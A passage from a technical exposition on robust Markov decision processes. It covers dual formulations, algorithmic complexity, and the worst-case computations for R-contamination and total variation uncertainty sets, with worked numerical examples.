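For $S$ next states, this is a search over $S$ probabilities that sum to 1. A dual form often reduces it to a search over one number. Suppose the set contains every distribution $p$ whose departure $D(p,\bar p)$ from the nominal distribution $\bar p$ is at most $\rho$. Instead of imposing this limit, let nature choose any distribution at all but charge it a price $\lambda\ge 0$ per unit of departure, with a refund of $\lambda\rho$:

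$$g(\lambda)=\min_{p}\;\Big\{\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')+\lambda\,\big(D(p,\bar p)-\rho\big)\Big\}.$$

For any distribution inside the set, the second term is zero or negative, so $g(\lambda)$ can never exceed the true worst case. If $D$ is convex in $p$ and $\rho$ is positive, the highest of these lower bounds equals the worst case:

$$\min_{p:\,D(p,\bar p)\le\rho}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')=\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\,g(\lambda).$$

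If $\lambda$ is too small, nature departs too far from $\bar p$, and if it is too large, nature departs less than the set allows. The best $\lambda$ balances the two. Using $\lambda$ helps because the minimisation inside $g$ no longer has a limit linking all the next states. For many measures of departure, it then has a closed formula or splits into a separate small problem for each nominal next state. An inexact search over $\lambda$ still gives a valid lower bound on the expected value, because every $\lambda \ge 0$ does.

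If linear inequalities $Cp\le b$ describe the set, each inequality has its own price, and duality also gives a method for evaluating a fixed policy. Take rewards that depend only on the state and action. The robust value of the policy is the largest $v$ that satisfies, in every state,

$$v(s)\le r(s,\pi(s))+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')\quad\text{for every allowed } p.$$

There are infinitely many constraints here, one for each $p$, but $v(s)$ satisfies them all exactly when it is at most the smallest of their upper bounds. By duality, this holds exactly when some vector $w\ge 0$ satisfies $-C^{\top}w=\gamma v$ and $v(s)\le r(s,\pi(s))-b^{\top}w$. Suilen and Pérez replaced the infinite family in each state with these few constraints. The result is an ordinary linear program (LP), which maximises a linear function subject to linear constraints. If each uncertainty set is defined by at most $m$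 inequalities, the LP has at most $(m+1)S$ variables.

### Polynomial algorithms at a fixed discount factor

On a finite state space, contamination, total variation and Wasserstein sets are all polyhedral, though describing them with linear inequalities sometimes requires auxiliary variables. Researchers settled much of the theory for polyhedral sa-rectangular sets in 2026.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is at most some fixed power of the length of the input. LPs can be solved in polynomial time, so a policy can be evaluated in polynomial time using the linear program above, whereas evaluation is NP-hard for non-rectangular sets. Suilen and Pérez studied the threshold problem, which is to decide whether any policy has a robust value of at least a given number. They proved that it is in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers can be checked in polynomial time,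 because some deterministic policy is optimal and we can check it by solving one LP. They also showed that robust policy iteration runs in polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed. For s-rectangular sets, where an optimal policy may need to randomise, they proved only that a polynomial amount of memory is enough, which still allows exponential running time.

Zhong and Ye showed that a single LP can also give the optimal robust value. For an ordinary MDP, the LP finds the smallest $v$ that is at least as large as every action's reward plus discounted next-state value. In the robust version the distribution $p$ is also unknown, so the constraints contain the product of $p$ and $v$ and are no longer linear. Zhong and Ye instead write the whole run of robust policy iteration as one LP. It contains a copy of the values, the dual variables and the best actions for each iteration, and each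 copy determines the policy in the next one. At a fixed discount factor, the LP has polynomial size and its solutions give the exact optimal value and all optimal stationary policies.

This LP is of theoretical rather than practical interest. Its single objective has to determine the copies in order, so earlier copies need far larger weights than later ones. With 1,000 states, ten actions per state and $\gamma=0.9$, there are about 290,000 copies, and the largest weight has more than six million digits.

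A stricter standard is strongly polynomial time, in which the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the number of states, actions and inequalities, not on how many digits the probabilities and rewards have. Zhong and Ye proved that robust policy iteration at a fixed discount factor needs on the order of

$$(K-S+1)\,\big[(1+G)(S^3+C_{\text{in}})+C_{\text{out}}\big]$$

operations. Here $C_{\text{in}}$ is the cost of the worst-case steps for one action per state, $C_{\text{out}}$ is their cost for all state-action pairs, and $G$ controls how many rounds it takes to evaluate a policy. The bound is strongly polynomial whenever all three are polynomial in the size of the problem.

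The difficulty is $G$, because an error that shrinks by a constant factor in each round may never reach zero. For total variation sets, Zhong and Ye used the fact that the worst distribution depends only on how the next states rank by value. If the current values rank the states correctly, nature's next choice is exactly the worst kernel. Otherwise the remaining error is at most a constant times the difference between the true values of two states ranked in the wrong order. The $S$ true values have up to $S(S-1)/2$ pairwise differences, but these fall into at most $2S-3$ size ranges, each running from one power of two to the next. The largest misordered difference drops to a lower range at least once every $T_\gamma$ rounds, so none remains after a number of rounds proportional to $S$. A ranking isn't enough for Wasserstein sets because nature's choice also depends on distances, but Zhong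 and Ye obtained a strongly polynomial bound for them too.

They could not cover every polyhedral set because that would have required a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming itself. They showed this with a single state, a single action that always returns to it, and $\gamma=1/2$. If the uncertain reward can be $c^{\top}x/2$ for any $x$ in a polyhedron, the robust value is the minimum of $c^{\top}x$ over that polyhedron, so computing it means solving an arbitrary bounded LP. Until recently, the best LP algorithms were only weakly polynomial. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that such algorithms may need more operations when the numbers in the data have more digits.

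OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming on 24 November 2026. Zhong and Ye had pointed out that such an algorithm would apply to their LP, which takes strongly polynomial time to construct. Every sa-rectangular RMDP with polyhedral uncertainty can therefore now be solved in strongly polynomial time at a fixed discount factor.

### When the discount factor is part of the input

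All of these guarantees get worse as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The discount factor $1-2^{-50}$ takes about 50 binary digits to write, but the bound for value iteration then exceeds $10^{15}$ sweeps. Policy iteration can also take exponentially many iterations, even on ordinary MDPs, if the discount factor is part of the input. Ordinary MDPs can still be solved in polynomial time in this case, as linear programs.

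Suilen and Pérez gave a reason to doubt that the same is true of robust MDPs. They showed that a polynomial-time algorithm for the threshold problem, with the discount factor as part of the input, would also solve parity games in polynomial time. Whether parity games can be solved that fast had been an open question for decades. In a parity game, two players move a token along the arrows of a graph with numbered nodes, and the winner depends on whether the largest number visited infinitely often is even or odd. A parity game can be converted into a game with discounted payoffs, which can then be converted into an RMDP where nature may choose any distribution over the possible successors of each action.

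A newer result removes that obstacle. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, lists among the new results a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic zero-sum games with perfect information, in which both players see every move. Parity games reduce to these games, so they can also be solved in polynomial time. An RMDP reduces to such a game too if the input lists the vertices (corner points) of each uncertainty set, because nature then has finitely many moves. RMDPs given in this form can therefore be solved in polynomial time for any discount factor. This includes R-contamination, whose set has at most $S$ vertices, one for each state on which nature can concentrate its share of the probability.

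Sets described by inequalities can have far too many vertices to list. Suppose there are 100 next states, each with probability 0.01, and nature may raise or lower each probability by up to 0.005. At a vertex, half the probabilities are at their upper limit and half are at their lower limit, which gives about $10^{29}$ vertices. The reduction to games doesn't produce a polynomial algorithm for such sets.

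A slightly weaker guarantee does apply to them. Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, compute the fixed point of any map that shrinks the largest gap between two points. Their algorithm keeps a cube that contains the fixed point and cuts an eighth off the length of every side in each round, after working out for each coordinate which face it can safely move inwards. The robust Bellman operator is such a map once we rescale the values to lie between 0 and 1. Applied to it, their bound on the number of operations and evaluations becomes

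$$\Big(\log\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon}\Big)^{O(\log^2 S)}.$$

This bound is quasipolynomial, meaning it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. It depends on $1/(1-\gamma)$ only through its logarithm, so a discount factor very close to 1 no longer makes the bound exponential.

### Why polynomial time is not enough

An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states $S$ can still need a lot of computation when $S$ is large. A million states is not unusual, since a 1,000 by 1,000 grid map already has that many positions. A full table of the nominal kernel has $S^2$ entries per action, which for a million states is $10^{12}$ entries, or eight terabytes at eight bytes per entry. Each round of exact policy evaluation solves a dense system of $S$ linear equations, which takes on the order of $10^{18}$ operations.

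The worst-case step can be a larger problem than the table. The LP for a Wasserstein set includes a transport plan, which is the amount of probability nature moves from each state to each other state. Like the table, the plan has $S^2$ entries, and each is a variable in the LP. With a million states, the worst-case step for one state and one action is therefore an LP with $10^{12}$ variables. With ten actions per state, one sweep of value iteration requires solving ten million of these LPs.

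Sparsity shrinks both the table and the transport plan. If each action can lead to only ten next states under the nominal kernel, the table needs ten entries per state-action pair. The transport plan needs only ten rows, because the other states have no probability to move, so it has $10^7$ variables. Nature may still move probability to any of the million states, so the reduced problem involves all of them.

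Storage is a bigger problem when states are continuous. The state of a robot arm with five joints consists of five angles and five velocities. Dividing each of these ten quantities into ten intervals gives a grid of $10^{10}$ cells. Storing one value per cell takes 80 gigabytes, and a full kernel table would have $10^{20}$ entries per action. Halving the width of the intervals multiplies the number of cells by 1,024.

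In state spaces like these, a worst-case step is infeasible if it requires a pass over all the states or a table over pairs of them, even if it takes only strongly polynomial time. A planner can usually draw next states from a simulator or a data set and compute the value of each. A worst-case step is therefore practical only if its dual form needs little more than an average over such samples and perhaps one fact about the whole state space, such as the lowest value of any state.

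## What does an R-contamination set assume, and why is it the cheapest?

For an R-contamination set, the worst-case step needs only an average over nominal next states and the lowest value of any state. The set at each state-action pair contains every mixture of the nominal distribution $\bar p$ with an arbitrary one:

$$\mathcal{P}_{s,a}=\big\{(1-R)\,\bar p(\cdot\mid s,a)+R\,q\;:\;q\text{ any distribution over states}\big\},\qquad 0\le R\le 1.$$

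The radius $R$ is thus the probability that the next state is drawn from nature's distribution $q$ rather than from the nominal kernel. Nature picks $q$ separately for each state-action pair, so the set is sa-rectangular. We assume for now that rewards depend only on the current state and action.

### From contaminated samples to contaminated transitions

The model comes from robust statistics. In 1964 Huber studied how to estimate the centre of a distribution when some of the data are bad. Loh's lecture slides give his set of distributions as $(1-\varepsilon)F_0+\varepsilon H$, where $F_0$ is the ideal distribution and $H$ can be any distribution. Huber then turned to hypothesis testing in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (1965). The classical test multiplies together one likelihood ratio per observation, so a single ratio near zero or infinity can determine the result. Huber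 proved that limiting each ratio to a fixed range gives the best worst-case performance for both contamination and total variation neighbourhoods.

A bad transition changes the state from which the system must continue, whereas a bad observation affects only one term of an estimate. In *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zou (2022) consider the R-contamination set suitable for systems that suffer random perturbations, adversarial attacks or outliers in sampling. The radius $R$ is a probability per step, so its meaning depends on how long a step lasts. With $R=0.1$, the probability of at least one contaminated transition in 20 steps is 0.88.

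*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves that a distribution $Q$ belongs to the set exactly when $Q(E)\ge(1-R)\,\bar p(E)$ for every event $E$. If $Q$ satisfies this, then $Q-(1-R)\bar p$ is non-negative and has total mass $R$, so dividing it by $R$ gives the required $q$. Hence no group of next states can lose more than a fraction $R$ of its nominal probability. In the four-state example, action A leads to its most likely next state with nominal probability 0.7. At $R=0.1$, nature cannot lower this below 0.63, but it can raise the probability of the state at position −1 from zero to 0.1.

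The set lies inside the total variation ball of radius $R$, because for every event

$$|Q(E)-\bar p(E)|=R\,|q(E)-\bar p(E)|\le R.$$

The total variation ball is usually larger than the R-contamination set. For action A, it also contains distributions that lower the probability of 0.7 to 0.6. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, note that the ball contains the R-contamination set but conclude that the ball is less conservative. It is more conservative, because the minimum over a larger set cannot be higher.

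### The worst-case step in one line

For a value function $v$, the expected next-state value under a member of the set is

$$(1-R)\sum_{s'}\bar p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')+R\sum_{s'}q(s')\,v(s').$$

Nature controls only the second sum. It is an average of values, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them, and nature attains that bound by putting all of $q$ on a state with the lowest value. The worst case is therefore

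$$(1-R)\,\mathbb{E}_{\bar p}[v]+R\,\min_{s'}v(s').$$

The lowest value in the four-state example is 0. With $R=0.1$, action A is worth $0.9\times8.2=7.38$ and action B is worth $0.9\times8.1=7.29$, so the planner still prefers A. No $R$ below 1 can reverse the ranking of two actions with the same immediate reward, because contamination multiplies both expected values by the same factor and adds the same amount to each.

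The minimum is the same for every state-action pair, so the planner computes it once per sweep of value iteration. It also has no dual variable to search for. With 1,000 states and ten actions in each, an ordinary sweep takes ten million multiplications. Contamination adds 999 comparisons for the whole sweep and a little arithmetic for each pair.

### Learning from one transition at a time

The worst case is also linear in $\bar p$, which makes it easy to estimate from samples. If we draw one next state $s'$ from the nominal distribution and compute $(1-R)\,v(s')+R\min v$, the result is correct on average. For action A, the estimate is 9, 5.4 or 0, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and its mean is 7.38. If the worst case were nonlinear in $\bar p$, plugging in a single sample would generally give a biased estimate.

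Wang and Zou used this property to adapt Q-learning, a standard algorithm that stores a value $Q(s,a)$ for every state-action pair and corrects one entry after each observed transition. Suppose the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in $s'$. With rewards in place of Wang and Zou's costs, the update is

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big(r+\gamma(1-R)\,V(s')+\gamma R\,\min_x V(x)\Big),$$

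where $V(x)=\max_b Q(x,b)$ and $\alpha$ is the step size. At $R=0$ this is ordinary Q-learning. Each update changes the value of only one state, so a program can keep the values in order and maintain a running minimum instead of searching the whole table every time. The learner never stores the nominal kernel. For 1,000 states with ten actions each, it needs 10,000 table entries, compared with ten million for the kernel.

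Wang and Zou proved that the table converges to the optimal robust values with probability 1 if the step sizes have an infinite sum but their squares have a finite one. They also bounded the number of transitions needed for an error of order $\varepsilon$. Up to logarithms, it is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2}+\frac{t_{\text{mix}}}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)},$$

where $\mu_{\min}$ is the long-run frequency of the least visited state-action pair and $t_{\text{mix}}$ measures how quickly the process forgets its starting point. This matches a 2020 bound for ordinary Q-learning to within a constant factor. An earlier sample-based method, by Roy and co-workers, replaced the uncertainty set with one that did not depend on the nominal kernel, and it converged only under a strict condition that ruled out discount factors close to 1. Wang and Zou's method needs no such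 condition.

Researchers still use the algorithm. Banerjee and Tsukamoto (2026), in *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning*, start it from a table that a language model predicts from a written description of the task. A more accurate initial table shrinks one term of the standard error bound but does not change the second term, which depends on the step size and can dominate. They found that the algorithm converges much faster in practice than this bound implies.

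### Gradient methods for larger problems

For problems with too many states for a table, Wang and Zou (2021) approximated the robust value of a fixed policy by a weighted sum of features, $V_\theta(s)=\phi(s)^\top\theta$. The samples come from the nominal kernel but the target is the value under the worst one, and ordinary temporal-difference learning, which nudges $\theta$ after each transition, may diverge under such a mismatch. They instead apply gradient descent to

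$$\big\|\Pi\,T^\pi V_\theta-V_\theta\big\|^2,$$

the squared difference between $V_\theta$ and its robust Bellman update after $\Pi$ projects that update back onto the features.

The minimum over states has kinks as a function of $\theta$, so they smooth it. In terms of rewards, they replace $\min_s V(s)$ with $-\frac{1}{\varrho}\log\sum_s e^{-\varrho V(s)}$, which approaches the minimum as $\varrho$ grows. In the exact, tabular problem this changes the values by at most

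$$\frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{\log S}{\varrho}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, $R=0.1$ and 1,000 states, keeping the error below 0.1 requires $\varrho$ to be about 680. The gradient also contains a product of two expectations, and estimating it would normally require two independent samples from the same state. A second weight vector, with a larger step size, estimates one of the factors, so a single run of experience is enough.

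The guarantee is weaker than in the tabular case. The objective isn't convex, and the method converges only to a stationary point, with an expected squared gradient that falls like $\log T/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps. At each update, the algorithm also recomputes the smoothed minimum by summing over every state, which is a serious drawback in the large problems where one would want features.

In their 2022 paper, Wang and Zou adjust the policy directly. They consider a policy $\pi_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$ and derive the gradient of its robust value. For a starting state or distribution $x$, let

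$$G(x)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-R)}\sum_s d_x(s)\sum_a\nabla\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a),$$

where $Q$ is the policy's robust action-value function and $d_x(s)$ is the share of discounted time the policy spends in $s$ under the nominal kernel, with discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$. If $\rho$ is the starting distribution and $s_{\min}$ is the state with the lowest robust value, the gradient is

$$G(\rho)+\frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\,G(s_{\min}).$$

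The second term appears because nature keeps returning the process to $s_{\min}$. The formula holds wherever the robust value is differentiable, which is almost everywhere, and gives a subgradient at the remaining points.

Wang and Zou proved that following this gradient leads to a globally optimal policy when the parameters are the action probabilities themselves. A smoothed version needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ steps to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, compared with $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for the ordinary policy gradient. If the learner must also estimate the values from samples, the bound is on the order of $\varepsilon^{-7}$ transitions.

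### The robust policy is an ordinary policy with a shorter horizon

The main objection to contamination sets is that the robust-optimal policy is the optimal policy of the nominal MDP with discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$. Wang, Ho and Petrik (2023) proved this in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* and offered it as evidence that the sets have limited applicability.

We can derive the result by evaluating a fixed policy $\pi$. Let $U$ be its ordinary value function under the nominal kernel with the smaller discount factor, and let $V$ be its robust value function with the original one. They satisfy

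$$U(s)=r_\pi(s)+\gamma(1-R)\,\mathbb{E}[U(s')],$$
$$V(s)=r_\pi(s)+\gamma(1-R)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]+\gamma R\,\min_x V(x).$$

Only the last term differs, and it is the same in every state. We therefore try $V=U+c$ for some constant $c$. Substituting this into the second equation and cancelling the terms of the first leaves

$$c=\gamma(1-R)\,c+\gamma R\,\big(\min_x U(x)+c\big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad c=\frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\,\min_x U(x).$$

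This solution is the robust value, because the robust equation has only one solution. The factor $\gamma R/(1-\gamma)$ is the expected discounted number of times that nature intervenes. The robust value is the value of one uninterrupted stretch from the current state, plus that number times the value of a stretch from the worst state.

An optimal policy for the smaller discount factor maximises $U$ in every state at once. It therefore also maximises the lowest value of $U$, and so both parts of $V$. Wang and colleagues reach the same conclusion by comparing the two Bellman operators. The last lines of their proof omit the factor $\gamma R$ from the constant, but this omission doesn't affect the policy.

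In the three-state example from the beginning, with $p=0.6$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $R=0.1$, the smaller discount factor is 0.81. Always taking action 1 gives $U=1.41$ at the start and $U=1.14$ in the bad state, which is the lowest value. The constant is $0.9\times1.14=1.03$, so the robust value at the start is $1.41+1.03=2.44$, compared with 2.84 under the nominal kernel.

The effective horizon of an ordinary MDP is $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $R=0.1$, the discount factor becomes 0.891 and the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 9. The horizon cannot exceed $1/R$, however close $\gamma$ is to 1.

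A shorter horizon can lead a planner to make a reckless choice. Suppose the planner must commit at the start to running a machine hard or gently. The machine earns 1.15 per step if run hard, but breaks down for good after 20 steps. It earns 1 per step forever if run gently. At $\gamma=0.99$, running it hard is worth 20.9 under the nominal kernel and running it gently is worth 100. With $R=0.1$, the robust values are 9.50 for running it hard and 9.17 for running it gently, so the robust planner runs it hard. This is the right choice if the machine really does have a one-in-ten chance of being destroyed at every step, whatever the planner does. If $R=0.1$ was only a rough allowance for errors in the estimated probabilities, the planner has given up most of the achievable reward.

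An R-contamination set also gives a planner no reason to stay away from danger beyond what the nominal kernel already justifies. Nature can send a robot over a cliff as easily from the middle of a field as from the edge, so planning against this set doesn't add a safety margin near the edge.

The equivalence reduces the computation further. Value iteration for $U$ converges at rate 0.891 instead of 0.99. For rewards between 0 and 1, it gives the robust values to within 0.01 after 80 sweeps, including the error in the constant, whereas the general bound for robust value iteration is 917 sweeps. Ordinary policy gradient with the smaller discount factor needs no smoothing and keeps the $\varepsilon^{-2}$ rate. To evaluate a fixed policy, one can run it under the nominal kernel and estimate $U$ with ordinary temporal-difference learning. The samples then match the value being estimated, which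 removes the mismatch that Wang and Zou's method for linear features had to correct.

### Where contamination still matters

The equivalence applies to the choice of policy but not to the robust value. A planner deciding whether to run a system at all, or comparing it with an alternative of known value, needs the robust value, which is the guaranteed 2.44 in the example. The nominal value is 2.84, and the smaller discount factor gives 1.41, so neither can replace it.

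When there are constraints, the difference in scale also affects the policy. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, maximise the worst-case reward while requiring other worst-case discounted totals, such as a measure of safe driving, to reach given thresholds. Their method gives each constraint a weight, finds the best policy for the weighted sum, and then adjusts the weights. The equivalence does not hold in general for the weighted sum, because the state with the lowest reward value may differ from the one with the lowest constraint value, and both lowest values depend on the policy.

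Zhang and colleagues avoid this by assuming a fail state that the system can never leave and where the reward and all constraint payoffs are zero. Since no payoff is negative, every minimum is then zero, and ordinary methods with discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$ find the best policy for any weights. But the thresholds must stay as they were set for the original discount factor. For example, if a constraint requires a discounted total of 5 at $\gamma=0.99$, a policy meets it under the nominal kernel with an average payoff of 0.05 per step. With a fail state and $R=0.1$, the worst-case total is only about 9.2 times the payoff per step, so the policy needs 0.545. Rescaling the threshold to the smaller discount factor would wrongly lower this requirement back to 0.05.

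The equivalence fails if the radius varies by state and action. The worst-case step then subtracts

$$R(s,a)\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\bar p}[v]-\min v\big)$$

from the nominal value, which penalises actions whose effects are less certain. If the planner has tested action B more thoroughly and gives it a radius of 0.05, its worst-case value in the four-state example rises to 7.70. Action A, with a radius of 0.1, stays at 7.38, so the planner switches to B. The computation is as cheap as before. This seems the best answer to the objection, because a single radius for the whole problem treats a well-tested action and an untested one alike.

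The equivalence also fails when rewards depend on the next state. Nature then minimises $r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')$, and the minimum can differ between state-action pairs even when $R$ is constant. Wang and colleagues state their result for any contamination set, and their general model allows such rewards, but their proof uses costs that depend only on the state and action.

### Continuous states without a search for the minimum

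In a continuous state space, the lowest value is much harder to estimate than the average. A few sampled next states give a reasonable estimate of the average but may miss the lowest point. If a neural network represents the value function, finding its minimum is a non-convex optimization problem over the whole state space, and the lowest output may come from a region where the network had no training data.

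With a constant radius, no constraints, and rewards that depend only on the state and action, the planner can skip this search. The constant $c$ raises the value of every state equally, so it doesn't affect which action is best. The planner can draw transitions from the nominal simulator or data set and run any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$. Zhang and colleagues also lowered the discount factor for a simulated racing car, in a problem with constraints and a fail state. They used fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly fits a value function to sampled transitions, and reduced the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.925 and 0.90, which corresponds to radii of about 0.026 and 0.053.

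The planner needs $\min U$ only if it must also compute the robust value. It then has to estimate $\min U$ once, after training, and any error in that estimate is multiplied by $\gamma R/(1-\gamma)$ in the robust value. This factor is 9.9 for $\gamma=0.99$ and $R=0.1$. With a fail state and non-negative rewards, $\min U$ is zero and the robust value equals $U$.

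## What does a total variation set assume, and what does its worst case require?

Under an R-contamination set, nature cannot choose which next states lose probability, because all of them lose the same fraction. A total variation set limits only the total amount of probability that nature moves, so nature can take it all from the best next states. For a nominal distribution $\bar p$ and a radius $\rho$ between 0 and 1, the set at one state-action pair is

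$$\mathcal{P}_{s,a}=\Big\{p\;:\;\tfrac12\sum_{s'}\big|p(s')-\bar p(s'\mid s,a)\big|\le\rho\Big\}.$$

Moving probability lowers one entry of the distribution and raises another, so each move appears twice in the sum, and the factor ½ corrects for this. The radius also limits how far the probability of any event can change. With $\rho=0.1$, an event with nominal probability 0.3 can have any probability from 0.2 to 0.4, and one with nominal probability 0.05 can become impossible.

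Suppose a simulator draws the next state from the nominal kernel, and an adversary may replace it with another. Under contamination, the adversary replaces the draw with probability $R$, without having seen it. Under total variation, the adversary sees the draw before deciding whether to replace it, but the overall probability of a replacement must not exceed $\rho$.

### Radii that differ by a factor of two

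Many papers leave out the ½ and limit the sum of absolute differences, the L1 distance. As Zhong and Ye note, a total variation radius of $\sigma$ is an L1 radius of $2\sigma$. The name of the distance does not reliably show which convention a paper uses. In *Robust ϕ-Divergence MDPs*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann use "variation distance" for the full sum. Their *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) includes the ½ and converts a total variation radius of 0.05 into an L1 radius of 0.10. Copying a radius from one paper into another paper's code without checking the convention can change which action is best.

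### The greedy worst case

Moving a unit of probability from one next state to another lowers the expected value by the difference between their values. Every move uses up the same amount of the radius, whichever states it connects. Nature's best plan is therefore greedy:

1. Sort the states by value.
2. Take probability from the highest-valued next state until none is left there, then from the next highest, and so on, until the total reaches $\rho$.
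3. Put all of it on the state with the lowest value.

In the four-state example, action A leads to states worth 10, 6 and 0 with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and action B always leads to a state worth 8.1. With $\rho=0.1$, nature moves 0.1 of the probability from each action's best state to the state worth 0. Action A is then worth $0.6\times10+0.2\times6=7.2$, and B is worth $0.9\times8.1=7.29$. The robust planner chooses B, although A is better under the nominal kernel and also under contamination with the same radius (7.38 against 7.29).

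Each unit of probability that nature moves lowers the value of A by 10 and of B by only 8.1, so B overtakes A when $\rho$ exceeds $0.1/1.9\approx0.053$. If the planner's code treats 0.1 as an L1 radius, nature can move only 0.05. A is then worth 7.70 and B 7.695, so the planner still chooses A.

As $\rho$ grows, the worst-case value of A falls along a line of slope −10 until the best state has no probability left at $\rho=0.7$, then along a line of slope −6 until it reaches zero at $\rho=0.9$. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, in *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, compute the worst case by tracing this curve, following the worst distribution as the radius grows from zero. At any moment exactly two probabilities change, as one state (the donor) loses probability and another (the receiver) gains it. For an unweighted L1 distance, the state with the lowest value is the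 only receiver, and the method takes on the order of $S\log S$ operations for $S$ states, the same order as sorting them.

Sorting often takes even less computation. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, the order of the states is the same for every state-action pair, so the planner needs to sort only once per sweep of value iteration. For 1,000 states, that takes about 10,000 comparisons, whereas an ordinary sweep with ten actions per state takes ten million multiplications. If rewards depend on the next state, the planner must sort the states by $r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')$ separately for each of the 10,000 state-action pairs.

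### A search for one threshold

Sorting requires a list of states, but the dual form does not. Suppose that nature pays a price $\lambda$ per unit of probability moved, as in the general dual form above. It then moves probability away from a state only if that state's value exceeds the lowest value by more than $\lambda$. Each nominal next state therefore contributes its own value or $\min v+\lambda$, whichever is lower. Writing $\tau$ for $\min v+\lambda$, we get

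$$\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\mathbb{E}_p[v]=\max_{\tau}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\bar p}\big[\min(v,\tau)\big]-\rho\,\big(\tau-\min v\big)\Big\},$$

where $\tau$ ranges from the lowest value of $v$ to the highest. The formula also holds for continuous states: Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*, state it for any continuous value function on a cube.

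$\tau$ is a cap on next-state values. Raising it increases the first term at a rate equal to the nominal probability that $v$ exceeds $\tau$, and the penalty at rate $\rho$. The best cap is therefore the smallest value that $v$ exceeds with nominal probability at most $\rho$. For A this is $\tau=10$, which gives $8.2-0.1\times10=7.2$. Any other cap gives only a lower bound, such as $5.4-0.6=4.8$ at $\tau=6$.

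### The mean of the worst outcomes

Once nature has taken $\rho$ of probability from the best outcomes, the probability left in place is the worst $1-\rho$ share of the nominal distribution. If $M(v)$ is the mean value of that share, the worst case is

$$\rho\,\min v+(1-\rho)\,M(v).$$

In finance, $M$ is called conditional value-at-risk. For action A, the worst 90% of outcomes consists of probability 0.1 at value 0, 0.2 at value 6 and 0.6 at value 10. Their mean is 8.0, and $0.9\times8.0=7.2$. The contamination formula is the same, except that it uses the ordinary mean, 8.2, in place of $M$.

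The total variation value is lower than the contamination value by $\rho$ times the difference between the mean of the best $\rho$ share of outcomes and the overall mean, so it penalises an action for its rare good outcomes. Suppose three actions have the same immediate reward and each have an expected next-state value of 8, the lowest state value is 0, and both radii are 0.1.

| Next-state value under the nominal kernel | Contamination | Total variation |
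|---|---|---|
| 8 for certain | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 10 with probability 0.8, otherwise 0 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| 17 with probability 0.1, otherwise 7 | 7.2 | 6.3 |

The action with a rare jackpot loses far more than the action with a one-in-five chance of the worst outcome. This larger loss is sensible if the planner estimated the jackpot's probability from a handful of observations. But it adds little protection against disasters, because nature can reach the worst state from any state, as under contamination.

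The first row of the table holds in general. If the nominal transition is deterministic, nature learns nothing from seeing the draw, and the total variation set is identical to the contamination set with $R=\rho$. So if the simulator is deterministic, the radius is constant, and rewards depend only on the current state and action, the robust policy is the ordinary optimal policy for the discount factor $\gamma(1-\rho)$.

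The same fact explains why the one-transition update that Wang and Zou used for contamination doesn't work for total variation. A single observed next state, treated as a distribution, has no spread. If a learner applies the total variation formula to one observation at a time and averages the results for action A, it gets the contamination value, 7.38, instead of the total variation value, 7.2. It has to estimate the threshold $\tau$ for each state-action pair from many transitions, or learn it as a function, as a version of fitted Q-iteration does.

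Total variation sets also shorten the planning horizon, much as contamination does. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a horizon of $H$ steps, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, prove that the robust values of the best and worst states differ by at most

$$\frac{1-(1-\rho)^H}{\rho}.$$

This difference is less than $1/\rho$ however long the process runs. For discounted rewards, their argument gives a bound of $1/(1-\gamma(1-\rho))$, which is about 9.2 when $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=0.1$. Without uncertainty, the difference could be as large as 100.

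### Nature can jump to any state

In a large state space, a planner can estimate the average of $\min(v,\tau)$ from nominal samples, but the formula also contains $\min v$, the lowest value over all states. That value may occur at a state that the nominal kernel never reaches from any state the planner has visited. The planner then can't find it by drawing more nominal samples, and searching for it has the same difficulties as under contamination.

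The worst state may also be physically out of reach. Action B leads to position −1, and nature moves some of that probability to position 2, although positions 0 and 1 lie in between. Total variation does not depend on the distance between states, so moving a given amount of probability across the whole state space counts the same as moving it to a neighboring state. The same issue arises more subtly in Lu and colleagues' inventory-control problem, where customer demand is uncertain. They replace a total variation ball around the demand distribution with a ball of the same radius around the distribution of the next stock level. The second ball is conservative because it can include stock levels that no demand could produce, such as those above the current level plus the new order.

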